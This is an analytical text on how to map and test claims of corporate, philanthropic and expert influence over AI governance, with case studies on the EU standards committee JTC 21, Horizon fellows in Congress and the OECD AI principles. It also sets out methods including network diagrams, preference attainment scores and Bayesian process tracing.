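Where the nodes sit on the page affects what readers see, even if the ties stay the same. In *The effect of spatial arrangement on judgments and errors in interpreting graphs*, McGrath, Blythe and Krackhardt (1997) showed 80 graduate students drawings of a network. Each student saw three of five arrangements of the same ties, and their perceptions of the network's structure changed with the arrangement. The study examined which actors looked prominent, which seemed to bridge groups and where the groups were, which are the things people consult an influence map to find out.

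Many drawing programs place nodes at random and then pull connected ones together, so two runs can produce different pictures from the same data. A mapmaker could also put trade association E in the middle of the five-actor diagram and institute C at the edge without breaking any rule. It helps to print the scores beside the names, and to draw the network twice and ask a colleague which actors look important in each version.

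### Influence that leaves no line

Some influence may need no tie at all, so even a complete network diagram could miss it. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power includes the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision.

A network diagram can miss anticipated reactions, in which officials drop an idea because they expect a powerful actor to object. The usual example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in two Indiana steel towns. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949, while neighbouring Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy. Crenson argued that the company's reputation kept the issue quiet for years, while the company itself did very little. A diagram of meetings and letters in Gary would have shown U.S. Steel as almost inactive. An attendance map of the Council of Europe treaty talks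 would give a similar picture of the companies that sat through them and said little.

Steven Lukes added in 1974 that power can also shape what people want or take for granted, so that they never think of objecting. The standards committee may be an example. An expert who worked on both the European and the international AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international committee had used a definition of risk that let companies weigh human rights against profit. Nobody there challenged it until the European committee considered it as a basis for complying with a law. The definition may have reflected corporate thinking that everyone on the international committee had absorbed, or it may have been a sensible definition for running a business that became a problem only when it was applied to human rights law.

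A membership map also omits influence that comes from controlling data or computing power. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, argue that technology companies are consolidating their hold on energy, chips, models and computing, and that debates about safety and regulation act as "decoys" that draw attention away from this. A supply-chain map can show who depends on whom for chips. A government that rents its computing from a company may hesitate to regulate it, even if the two never discuss the matter. The claim about decoys is much harder to check. Vertesi and colleagues hold that even critics of the industry help to build its momentum, and it is difficult to see what evidence would count against this.

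Critics of Bachrach and Baratz objected that nobody could study non-decisions reliably. Crenson responded by comparing two places with a similar problem, only one of which acted on it. On AI, a researcher could list the proposals in a forum's opening consultation, note the draft in which any of them disappeared, and check whether another forum took those up. Interviews can add ideas that officials didn't write down because they thought them hopeless. An empty space on a network diagram is not a sign of hidden power unless there is evidence of this kind to support that reading.

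### An accusation against technology companies

Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation accuses large technology companies of dominating JTC 21. The committee publishes no member list, so the group searched LinkedIn and other web pages and found 143 people who were involved by their own account or someone else's. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

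This is a missing-data problem, and the group acknowledges in its note on methods that the list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of experts at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the search missed 57 people, and the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing people belonged to either, to 68%, if all of them did. There is a fairly obvious reason to expect a bias in who lists themselves online, since consultants use LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants mostly don't, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees none. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, gave the 55% as a share of "the 143 members taking part", without saying that the list was incomplete.

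In that first reply, the European Commission accepted that industry had the majority and defended this as natural for highly technical work. In February 2026 it instead cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many members had answered, and the membership may have changed in the meantime.

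The definitions could account for much of the gap. Corporate Europe Observatory counts the 24 consultants as part of industry. If the consultants had ticked "independent" on a questionnaire, the company share of the same list would be 38%. Consultants on the committee don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so an outsider can't tell which count is more accurate.

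Counting seats cannot show influence, but the investigation also has interviews, which are stronger evidence. One anonymous expert remembered that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen employees of one company support each other while representing different countries. A good diagram would reveal these shared employers, whereas participants at the meetings hear only each person's name and country.

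The dispute over the ISO/IEC 42001 standard comes closest to a test of who got their way. According to an expert on the committee, large American technology companies pushed to use it, largely unchanged, as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. The committee decided instead to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled it unsuitable for that part of the Act. The companies lost, but the dispute delayed the committee by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that the delay suited the companies. The companies may also have had more success with other standards. More than a third of the standards in progress closely resembled international ones, and corporate representatives had edited six of the seven international standards for which the committee's records listed an editor.

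The investigation includes no reply from Microsoft or the other companies. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits. Asked about a 2024 meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office, the Commission said that the national standards body hosting a meeting can choose the venue, and that the next meeting took place at a university in Bath.

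The accusation is sound as a claim about access and resources. But "dominated" describes results, and as of February 2026 the Commission had not yet approved any of the standards. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the academics Yeung and Shaw argue more carefully that well-resourced companies have the opportunity to influence the content of standards.

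### An accusation against philanthropic funders

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, retold this as the story of an organisation "covertly wielding influence". Three of the senators with fellows, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were the majority leader's main partners on AI legislation. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

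The people named disputed what the money and the placements meant, but not that they existed. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit started with Open Philanthropy's money, ran the fellowship. According to The New American, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told reporters that the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Horizon later said in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. (Effective altruism is a movement for doing good using evidence and calculation, and many of its members worry about catastrophic AI risks.)

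These replies are relevant but don't settle the matter. A foundation doesn't need to choose the fellows if it has already chosen the organisation that selects them. But Lazzaro's account also doesn't show that the placements led to influence, because it names no bill, clause or amendment that a fellow changed. The Politico passage it quotes is more guarded, reporting that critics "fear" the network will divert Congress from more immediate rules.

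The Washington Examiner's later article on Horizon comes closer to a specific case of influence. Senator Jim Banks, whose office hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority in buying the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The topic and timing fit, so this is a good lead. But national security hawks also favour restricting chip exports, and an office already worried about China would have had its own reasons to host a technology expert and write the bill, which would produce the same pattern without any influence, as with the invented offices above.

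Similarity also complicates the case of Buchanan and the White House. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had spent his whole career working to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that he answered only to the president and senior staff. The newspaper acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. If that happened here, the money may have mattered without changing anyone's opinion, by making one kind of expert easier to hire than another. To test that, a researcher would have to find out who else was considered for the job.

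Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, made a different accusation against Horizon, a conflict of interest. This accusation is easier to judge from a diagram, because a conflict of interest requires only a duty and a competing interest, whether or not the interest changed a decision. But Stretton said the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, which treats a foundation as the same thing as the companies in which it or its donors had a stake. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

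### What diagrams do well

Both accusations were useful, even where they were overstated, because they gave other people a starting point for investigation. Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about the standards committee to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the Ombudsman's inquiry in September 2025, asked the Commission for the names and affiliations of the committee's members. The answer showed that the Commission lacked information that no diagram could supply. The committee's online platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert, so the Commission could not look up who employed them.

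The inquiry ended in November 2026. The case record for the European Commission (2026) reply lists the outcome as no maladministration, but the complaint had more success as a demand for better records. Two days after the decision, the Ombudsman urged the Commission to get more openness from the bodies that write the standards, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

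Diagrams also make it easier to spot a name that appears in two places. The Commission had previously used the consultancy EY to assess draft standards. EY also had people on JTC 21 and worked for companies in the industry, so it might have reviewed standards that its own staff had helped to write. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about this, the Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards.

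## Testing whether a participant changed the outcome

A map or a citation trace can show that a company had the chance to affect a text. To know whether it did, a researcher would have to compare the real outcome with one in which the company stayed away, which nobody can observe. But some evidence would be hard to explain if the company had made no difference, and a researcher can go looking for it. A test of a single claim of influence has five steps:

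1. State the outcome, and what it would have been without the actor.
2. Record what each actor wanted, from sources that predate the decision.
3. Compare the drafts to find out what changed and when.
4. List the other causes that could have produced the same change.
5. Look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false.

### A claim specific enough to be wrong

The claim that advocacy groups influenced the Council of Europe treaty is almost impossible to disprove, because any trace of their ideas in the text would support it. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, advises evaluators to specify which document one organisation supplied, how the other organisation used it and which section of the final text resulted. A testable claim about the treaty would be that the groups' written proposals led the negotiators to require impact assessments in Article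 16, and that the treaty would not otherwise have required them.

The second half of the claim, the counterfactual, is harder to establish because the negotiators may have already settled on impact assessments and borrowed only the groups' phrasing.

It also helps to decide in advance how large a change has to be to count. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The EU did not set up the fund, and it left other decisions to international bodies, as the forum wanted. The case study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür objects that a group should count as highly influential if it achieves its aims. Both readings rest on the same facts, so more evidence would not settle the disagreement.

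### What each actor wanted beforehand

Once a text is final, participants may misremember or misstate what they wanted, so the researcher needs a record of their positions from before the decision. Consultation responses are a good source because they are dated and many organisations answer the same questions.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation, held a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It uses 505 of the 1,216 responses, all from organisations located in the EU. Respondents rated the importance of six concerns about AI, such as discrimination, and six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings that the paper's statistical model predicts for each type of organisation.

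| Respondent | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted laxer rules than the other groups did, but on average they still considered the requirements important. Technology companies' average rating of the requirements (4.06) did not differ clearly from that of other businesses (4.22). The gap between businesses and the other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

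The study measures what these organisations wanted but does not test whether any of them affected the AI Act. To test that with the same data, a researcher would have to place the Commission's proposal and the final law on a comparable scale. This is difficult because the same score can reflect different demands. Two organisations can both give human oversight a 5 while one wants a person to approve every decision and the other wants a yearly review. The consultation also closed more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the responses are a poor guide to what companies wanted from the rules on general-purpose models that legislators added later.

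Stated positions can be tactical too. A company that would be content with moderate rules may ask for none, expecting to compromise with officials. Dür considers this a critical problem for any method that compares positions with outcomes, and interviewing the company afterwards doesn't solve it.

### Scoring how much each actor got

Preference attainment is how much closer the final text is to an actor's stated position than the starting text was:

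preference attainment = |draft − position| − |final text − position|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the distance counts, not its direction. Suppose coders rate a rule's strictness from 0 (no obligations) to 10, and they rate the draft 8 and the final text 5. A company wanted 3 and a large state wanted 4. The company's distance from the text fell from 5 to 2, and the state's fell from 4 to 1, so both score 3. The score cannot show which of them moved the text, or whether either did.

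In this example, every actor that wanted a strictness of 5 or less scores 3, including a firm that wanted no rule and never contacted anyone.

The result also depends on the starting point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) finds that assessments of success differ according to whether they consider the reversion point, the situation that would follow if the parties agreed on nothing. Suppose that failure to agree would leave no rule, or 0 on the scale, and that an advocacy group wanted 9.

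| Actor | Position | Score measured from the draft | Score measured from no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Large state | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Advocacy group | 9 | −3 | 5 |

The advocacy group did worst when the outcome is compared with the draft and best when it is compared with having no rule. Both comparisons are worth reporting because states were free to abandon the treaty.

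The group may have had influence even though it lost ground relative to the draft. If the text would have fallen to 3 without its campaign, the group kept the rule two points stricter. Dür calls this counteractive lobbying, and a score based only on positions and texts cannot capture it. Averages over many issues can also hide influence, because a group that wins on only 20% of issues may have won on every issue it cared about.

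Preference attainment can pick up the results of secret lobbying, which is a big advantage over tracing a single decision. Researchers can also apply it to many decisions and see whether one kind of actor consistently gets more of what it wants. Dür reports that an American project covering 98 issues found business only slightly more successful than other actors and money a weak predictor of success. Nobody has done this for the intergovernmental texts on AI, and there may be too few of them for a reliable average.

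### How often drafts change anyway

Comparing successive drafts narrows down when a change happened, which rules out later submissions as its cause. It does not show that the change was made because someone had asked for it. American rulemaking is a good place to test that inference, because agencies publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) split 29 sets of environmental rules into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. They used a language model to match public comments to the obligations they addressed. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

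So a change that a company asked for may well be one of the many that would have happened anyway. The difference between 69.0% and 51.5% also shrinks within a single rulemaking, enough that it could be due to chance. One possible reason is that contentious rules attract more comments and more revisions. Obligations with at least one opponent among the commenters were no more likely to change than those with at least one supporter (62.3% and 68.3%), which doesn't fit well with the idea that agencies simply give way to the louder side.

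Measuring a change is difficult in itself. Andrew Leahey wrote on the regulation blog Notice & Comment that only one-third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule. Fan and Yao point out that the grammatical matching he pioneered can't tell whether a reworded obligation still has the same effect. Their own software scored how similar two passages were, but when they checked it by hand, it also failed to separate editorial changes from substantive ones. Replacing "shall" with "should" barely alters a sentence but can remove a duty, so a person has to read the drafts.

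An official's acknowledgement is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Tran and colleagues report that Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Often an agency cited a comment only to turn it down, especially when a well-funded organisation had sent it. In Love's view, such citations help an agency to defend its rule in court and still leave it free to decide as it likes.

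The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports slightly more success for commenters on economically important rules, where agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. But requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, much more often than substantive requests. An organisation that counts every accepted suggestion as a success can therefore build an impressive record from clarifications.

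These American figures don't carry over to the OECD or the G7, but they suggest two checks to make when reading a forum's consultation report. If the forum thanks an organisation for its input, the researcher should look for the sentence that changed. If a sentence did change, the researcher should check how much of the surrounding text changed without anyone asking.

### Power, luck and other causes

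In the scoring example, the company may have been lucky that a large state wanted nearly the same thing. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses an article in which the political theorist Brian Barry distinguished luck from decisiveness. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. An actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome.

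Suppose companies had an 80% chance of getting the treaty's weak private-sector clause without lobbying, because the United States and its allies wanted it too, and an 85% chance with lobbying. Their luck is 0.80 and their decisiveness only 0.05. Lukes and Haglund give a similar example about countries. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

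Barry's definition of power suggests that researchers can find better evidence in clauses on which the company and the large state disagreed. If the text still moved towards the company's position, they can rule out the state's preferences as a rival explanation.

The political scientist Keith Dowding took the argument further and called capitalists "systematically lucky", because the structure of society gives them much of what they want even when they do nothing. Lukes and Haglund reject this, arguing that chance is not a plausible explanation when outcomes keep matching a group's interests. Businesses constrain governments through ordinary investment decisions, as well as through lobbying and the media, and political choices determine how much of this power they have.

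A company's lobbyists might persuade a trade ministry to adopt a position in January, and the ministry's diplomats might defend it at a forum in June. A map that starts in June would make the company look lucky, as if the diplomats just happened to agree with it. A company should be called lucky only if the ministry held the position before the company had any contact with it.

The other rival explanations depend on the case. Another organisation may have asked for the same change, the forum's staff may have planned it, a news event may have alarmed every delegation, or the drafters may have copied an older text. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, insist on naming such rivals one by one, because "the company had no influence" could be true in countless ways. They illustrate this with a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the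 scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if that suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it.

### Evidence that would be surprising otherwise

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each action and causal link should have left. World Bank evaluators begin by asking what that evidence might be. If advocacy groups brought about Article 16, there should be a dated proposal, a sign that an official read it, a delegation that raised it and a draft in which the requirement first appeared.

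Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much each trace should change a researcher's mind:

new belief = (b × p) / (b × p + (1 − b) × q)

Here b is the belief in the claim before seeing the evidence, p is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and q is the chance of finding it if the claim is false. The strength of the evidence depends on how much p exceeds q. Evidence that would probably turn up either way does little to support the claim, however impressive it looks.

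Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a company changed a clause, then learns that the company and the drafters sat on the same committee. This would be very likely if the company changed the clause (0.9), but also quite likely if it didn't (0.7), since large companies sit on many committees. The updated probability is (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7), or about 36%.

Now suppose the researcher instead finds that distinctive wording in the clause first appeared in the company's private submission. The chance of finding this might be only 0.6 if the company had influence, because drafters often rephrase what they borrow, and 0.1 if it had none. The probability that the company had influence then rises from 30% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%.

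All these numbers are illustrative. The table adds two kinds of evidence, using Befani's example values, and shows how a 30% belief changes if a proper search finds nothing.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared committee membership | 0.90 | 0.70 | 36% | 13% |
| Broad agreement between the actor's paper and the resulting document | 0.95 | 0.50 | 45% | 4% |
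| The actor gave the drafters confidential early versions of its paper | 0.70 | 0.15 | 67% | 13% |
| Distinctive wording that first appears in the actor's private submission | 0.60 | 0.10 | 72% | 16% |

Broad agreement does little to confirm the claim, but its absence nearly refutes it. Evaluators call this a hoop test, because a true claim should be able to jump through the hoop. Matching text is a "smoking gun", which is convincing if found and less damaging to the claim if missing. Befani classifies the confidential drafts as "straw in the wind", the usual label for weak evidence, although by her own numbers they would raise a 50% belief in the claim to 82%. This example supports Fairfield and Charman's view that such labels are unnecessary because confirmation is always a matter of degree.

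The last column applies only if the researcher could have found the evidence. The Council of Europe's drafting papers are classified, so failing to find a company's wording in them is not evidence against its influence. Dür warns that process tracing tends to underestimate influence because researchers mistake gaps in the sources for gaps in the causal chain.

The result is also only as reliable as the estimate of q. If the company and the drafters both worked from the same unpublished standard, the matching words would be about as likely without any influence as with it, so they would not help distinguish influence from a shared source. Even raising q from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower the 72% to 46%. Matching words are also better evidence that the company supplied the wording than that it changed the policy, because drafters who had already chosen the policy may have borrowed the words to save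 time.

Confirmation bias tends to make q too low. Befani describes evaluators who study one organisation's contacts with the drafters in detail and forget that others were also in touch with them, or that a rival group published a similar paper. Evaluators can counter this by spending as much time searching the other groups' submissions as the favoured group's.

A second mistake is to count related evidence twice. If the shared committee and the distinctive wording were independent, together they would raise the belief to 77%. But if the committee asked its members for written submissions, a seat and a submission partly reflect the same fact. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to judge each new item in light of the evidence already counted.

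The result also depends on the 30% starting belief. Someone who started at 10% would reach 40% after seeing the wording, while someone who started at 50% would reach 86%. Fairfield and Charman suggest reporting how many times likelier the evidence is under one explanation than another, here six times, and letting readers supply their own starting belief. They accept that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness".

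Other scholars have questioned whether the method is worth the effort, and Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) reply with a much more positive view in *Understanding Bayesianism*. For a single clause in a voluntary text, having to write down q is probably more useful than the arithmetic, because two people who disagree about a company's influence can then see whether they disagree about the facts or about how often such wording turns up by coincidence.

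### Interviews and records requests

Interviews can uncover conversations that left no written record, but almost everyone involved has a reason to distort their account. Dür lists the main reasons. Lobbyists may exaggerate their success to show members that their fees are well spent, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against them. People may inflate a rival's influence to provoke a backlash. Decision-makers like to say that nobody influences them. In European trade policy, advocacy groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power.

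Outside experts have less at stake, but Dür suspects that they often generalise from famous cases or repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful. A survey that asks experts who is influential, like the interviews on capture in American AI policy, therefore measures reputation. It also rarely shows what the actor is supposed to have changed.

Officials also tend to give flattering accounts of what influences them. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. That may well be true, but few officials would tell a researcher if they had also valued a call from a senator's donor.

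The same formula can help to weigh testimony. The probability that an advocacy group claims to have changed a clause might be 0.9 if it did and 0.6 if it didn't, so the claim would raise a 30% belief only to 39%. An official's admission to having pasted in a company's paragraph is stronger evidence, because the official has every reason to keep quiet about it. Officials rarely admit this even when they have done it, so the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.05. That six-to-one ratio is the same as for the distinctive wording, and it also raises the belief to 72%.

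Befani warns against treating an official's praise for an organisation as conclusive when the two have good relations. The researcher should look for other motives behind the praise. It helps to ask which sentence changed, how it read before, who objected and when. People also arrange unconnected events into a story when they remember them, so it is best to ask these questions before showing the interviewee the final text.

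Some researchers combine the sources systematically. Dür describes a method that compares an actor's view of its own influence with the views of other key players and then with the researcher's own reconstruction. The finding is stronger if all three agree. The method has no rule for deciding between them when they disagree, so the researcher has to explain who had a reason to mislead.

Records requests avoid some of these problems because the documents date from before anyone knew the outcome. Tran and colleagues filed a request under the US Freedom of Information Act for 146 comments on AI that an agency had not published. The most useful records for testing influence are private submissions, emails with attachments and marked-up drafts, because they can show which version of a sentence came first.

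A record that a participant sent a paper does not show that anyone read it. Influence on intergovernmental texts is even harder to trace, because freedom of information laws generally let governments withhold documents whose release could damage foreign relations. A researcher can send the same request to several participating governments in case one releases more than the others. A refusal should not count as evidence of influence, since a government would also refuse to release documents showing that it had ignored the participant.

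### From influence to capture

The easiest evidence of regulatory capture to find is that a rule suits an industry, but it is also the weakest. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

The definition of capture has two parts, industry influence and public harm, and each needs its own evidence. If the two judgements are independent, someone who is 72% sure that a company changed a clause and 50% sure that the change harmed the public should be only about 36% sure of capture.

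Once there is solid evidence that a participant influenced the outcome, it is easy to skip judging whether that influence was capture. Suppose that the drafters weakened a testing requirement after a company told them privately that no laboratory could perform the test. The company's submission might contain the exact wording they adopted, and an official might confirm that it changed their minds. That would be excellent evidence of influence, but whether it was capture would depend on whether the company was right about the test and what the drafters put in its place.

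## Following expert advice into the OECD principles and the G7 code of conduct

Outside experts helped prepare the OECD's 2019 AI principles, and companies helped design the questionnaire used to monitor the G7's 2023 code of conduct. Public records are complete enough to trace their advice from one document to the next, but they rarely show whose advice led to a particular sentence.

Each link in the two chains gets one of three grades. A link is documented if the people responsible for a text have recorded where it came from. It is probable if the wording, the dates and a known route all fit but none of those people has recorded the link. It is unknown if the evidence would look much the same without the link.

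### Who sat in the expert group

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee, which consists of government delegates, agreed to form an expert group to work out what AI principles should cover. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris and once each at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and in Dubai. The OECD's list of participants names 55 members. The table groups them by where they worked and who put them forward.

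| | By employer | By nomination |
|---|---|---|
| National government | 25 | 31 |
| European Commission | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO | 1 | 0 |
| Company | 9 | 0 |
| Business association | 0 | 4 |
| University or research institute | 11 | 0 |
| Union | 2 | 2 |
| Civil society | 4 | 2 |
| Engineers' and internet bodies | 1 | 1 |
| Invited individually | – | 13 |

The employer column counts each member once. Public agencies and research funders count as government, and all four Business at OECD nominees count as company staff. Michel Morvan, who headed both a research institute and a software company, also counts as company staff. Counting him as a researcher instead would leave eight company members and twelve researchers. The count leaves out 17 other people whom the OECD thanks for their contributions, including an IBM researcher and the chair of the international standards committee on AI.

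Nine members of the group came from companies, but a map based on nominations would count only four of them as business members. The other five were invited as experts, including Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Six of the governments' nominees were researchers, so governments have fewer members when counted by employer than by nomination. Companies had more than twice as many members as civil society, but national and Commission officials held 27 of the 55 seats, one short of a majority.

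Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and the committee that would receive its advice. A Mexican regulator and a Slovenian researcher moderated the subgroup on what AI is, and an American official and a French researcher moderated the one on the life cycle of AI systems. Companies had seats in the group, but none of their representatives chaired it or moderated a subgroup.

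### What governments kept from the proposal

The OECD has documented the link between the experts and the Recommendation. It records that the committee drew on the group's final output document to develop a draft, and that it consulted other OECD bodies. The committee approved the draft on 14–15 March 2019, weeks after the experts' last meeting, and the Council adopted it on 22 May.

How much the experts contributed is less clear, because some accounts describe their influence more strongly than others. One OECD page states that the group's proposal "formed the basis" for the principles, while the abstract of the group's own OECD paper says only that the work "informed" the draft. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in the group, describes proposals that the OECD reviewed and developed further. All three descriptions would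 be defensible even if governments had rewritten nearly every sentence of the proposal.

Governments kept the structure the experts proposed. *AI at the OECD* (Wyckoff, 2019), a slide presentation by an OECD official, lists the experts' output as five principles for trustworthy AI, four recommendations for national policy and one for international cooperation. The adopted text has five principles and five recommendations, the last on international cooperation. The slides do not give the experts' wording, so it is unknown whether governments strengthened or weakened any particular principle. Governments probably added the instructions for the committee to develop measurements and report back after five years, since only the Council can instruct its committees.

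Civil society groups claimed some of the credit. CSISAC, the council that represents them at the OECD, wrote in *OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) that they "played a key role". Marc Rotenberg, the president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, held one of the council's two seats. In November 2018, while the experts were still meeting, he urged OECD governments to endorse the Universal Guidelines for AI, a text backed by more than 200 experts and 50 organisations. He also called for guidelines that "safeguard democratic values and human rights" (EPIC, 2018).

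Under the adopted principles, organisations that develop or use AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because governments put such words into many texts, including the title of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The Recommendation's preamble mentions work in non-governmental forums but does not name the Universal Guidelines. Rotenberg and the company members had documented access, but their effect on the wording is unknown.

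### The definition, version by version

The definition of an AI system is easier to trace because the experts' version is public. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reproduce it in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a study of how such definitions spread. The table tracks the main elements of the experts' version through the OECD's 2019 Recommendation, its 2023 revision, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty.

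| Element | Experts | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | AI Act | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Objectives | "given set" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Input | From machines or humans | Not mentioned | "the input it receives" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Recommendations, predictions, decisions | Same three | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
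| Environments | "real and/or virtual" | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems "vary in their levels" | As OECD 2019 | As OECD 2023 |

In 2019, governments kept the experts' opening phrase and the three kinds of output. They cut the description of how a system perceives its surroundings, turns those perceptions into models and uses the models to find options. They also specified that humans define the objectives. Sun and colleagues credit the experts' paper with the phrase about autonomy, but the definition they reproduce doesn't include it. Governments may have moved the phrase into their definition from elsewhere in the paper.

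The experts' paper came out after the Recommendation, since its abstract mentions the adoption. Someone could have edited the experts' definition in the meantime, which would weaken this comparison. But anyone editing it to match the Recommendation would presumably have removed the plain differences between the two texts, so the paper probably preserves the group's version.

The definition also has an older source, a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Sun and colleagues compare the diagrams to show that the experts based their account of an AI system on this book. Neither man is on the member list, so a map of seats would omit two people whom a citation trace would find.

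### The 2023 and 2024 revisions

After 2019 the OECD made expert advice a permanent arrangement. Its Network of Experts on AI, or ONE AI, first met in early 2020 and advises through several expert groups. Under the network's terms of reference (OECD, 2024), each member country can nominate up to two experts per group. Business, unions, civil society and internet engineers nominate through their own bodies, and the co-chairs or the OECD's staff can invite others.

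The terms also help with drawing the ties:

- Observers have nearly the same role as members, who only get priority when a meeting room is too small. In the Council of Europe talks, by contrast, observers could not enter the drafting group.
- A group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, which comes to roughly ten to thirteen hours a year. That is more contact than a summit offers, but hardly a close working relationship.
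- Groups aim for full consensus but can settle for "rough consensus", which needs only a bare majority. An expert's name on a group's list is therefore no proof that the expert agreed with its advice.
- Members may not disclose discussions or papers without permission, and published summaries normally leave out who said what.

Two different OECD groups have used the abbreviation AIGO. The first was the 2018 expert group, which was temporary and included company staff. In 2022 the OECD gave the same abbreviation to its new Working Party on AI Governance, a permanent body whose members are mainly national officials. Software that matched names would merge the two.

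The working party and its parent committee approved the new definition in a joint session on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The OECD explained each edit. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text or images, and "implicit" objectives to cover systems such as ChatGPT, which acquire some of their aims in training. It changed the wording on autonomy because the old version could unintentionally suggest a single system whose autonomy rises and falls.

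The Council revised the principles themselves in May 2024, after the committee prepared a report through the working party. The new text covers misinformation, deliberate misuse and the environment, and calls for ways to override or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. The OECD's history of both revisions credits the governments' committees and does not describe what the network contributed. The network's influence on the revisions is therefore unknown, and its confidentiality rule would make even a large influence hard to find.

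Under the 2019 OECD principles, people harmed by an AI system's outcome should be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 revision adds the sources of data, but calls for plain information only "where feasible and useful". A separate line still calls for information that lets people challenge an output.

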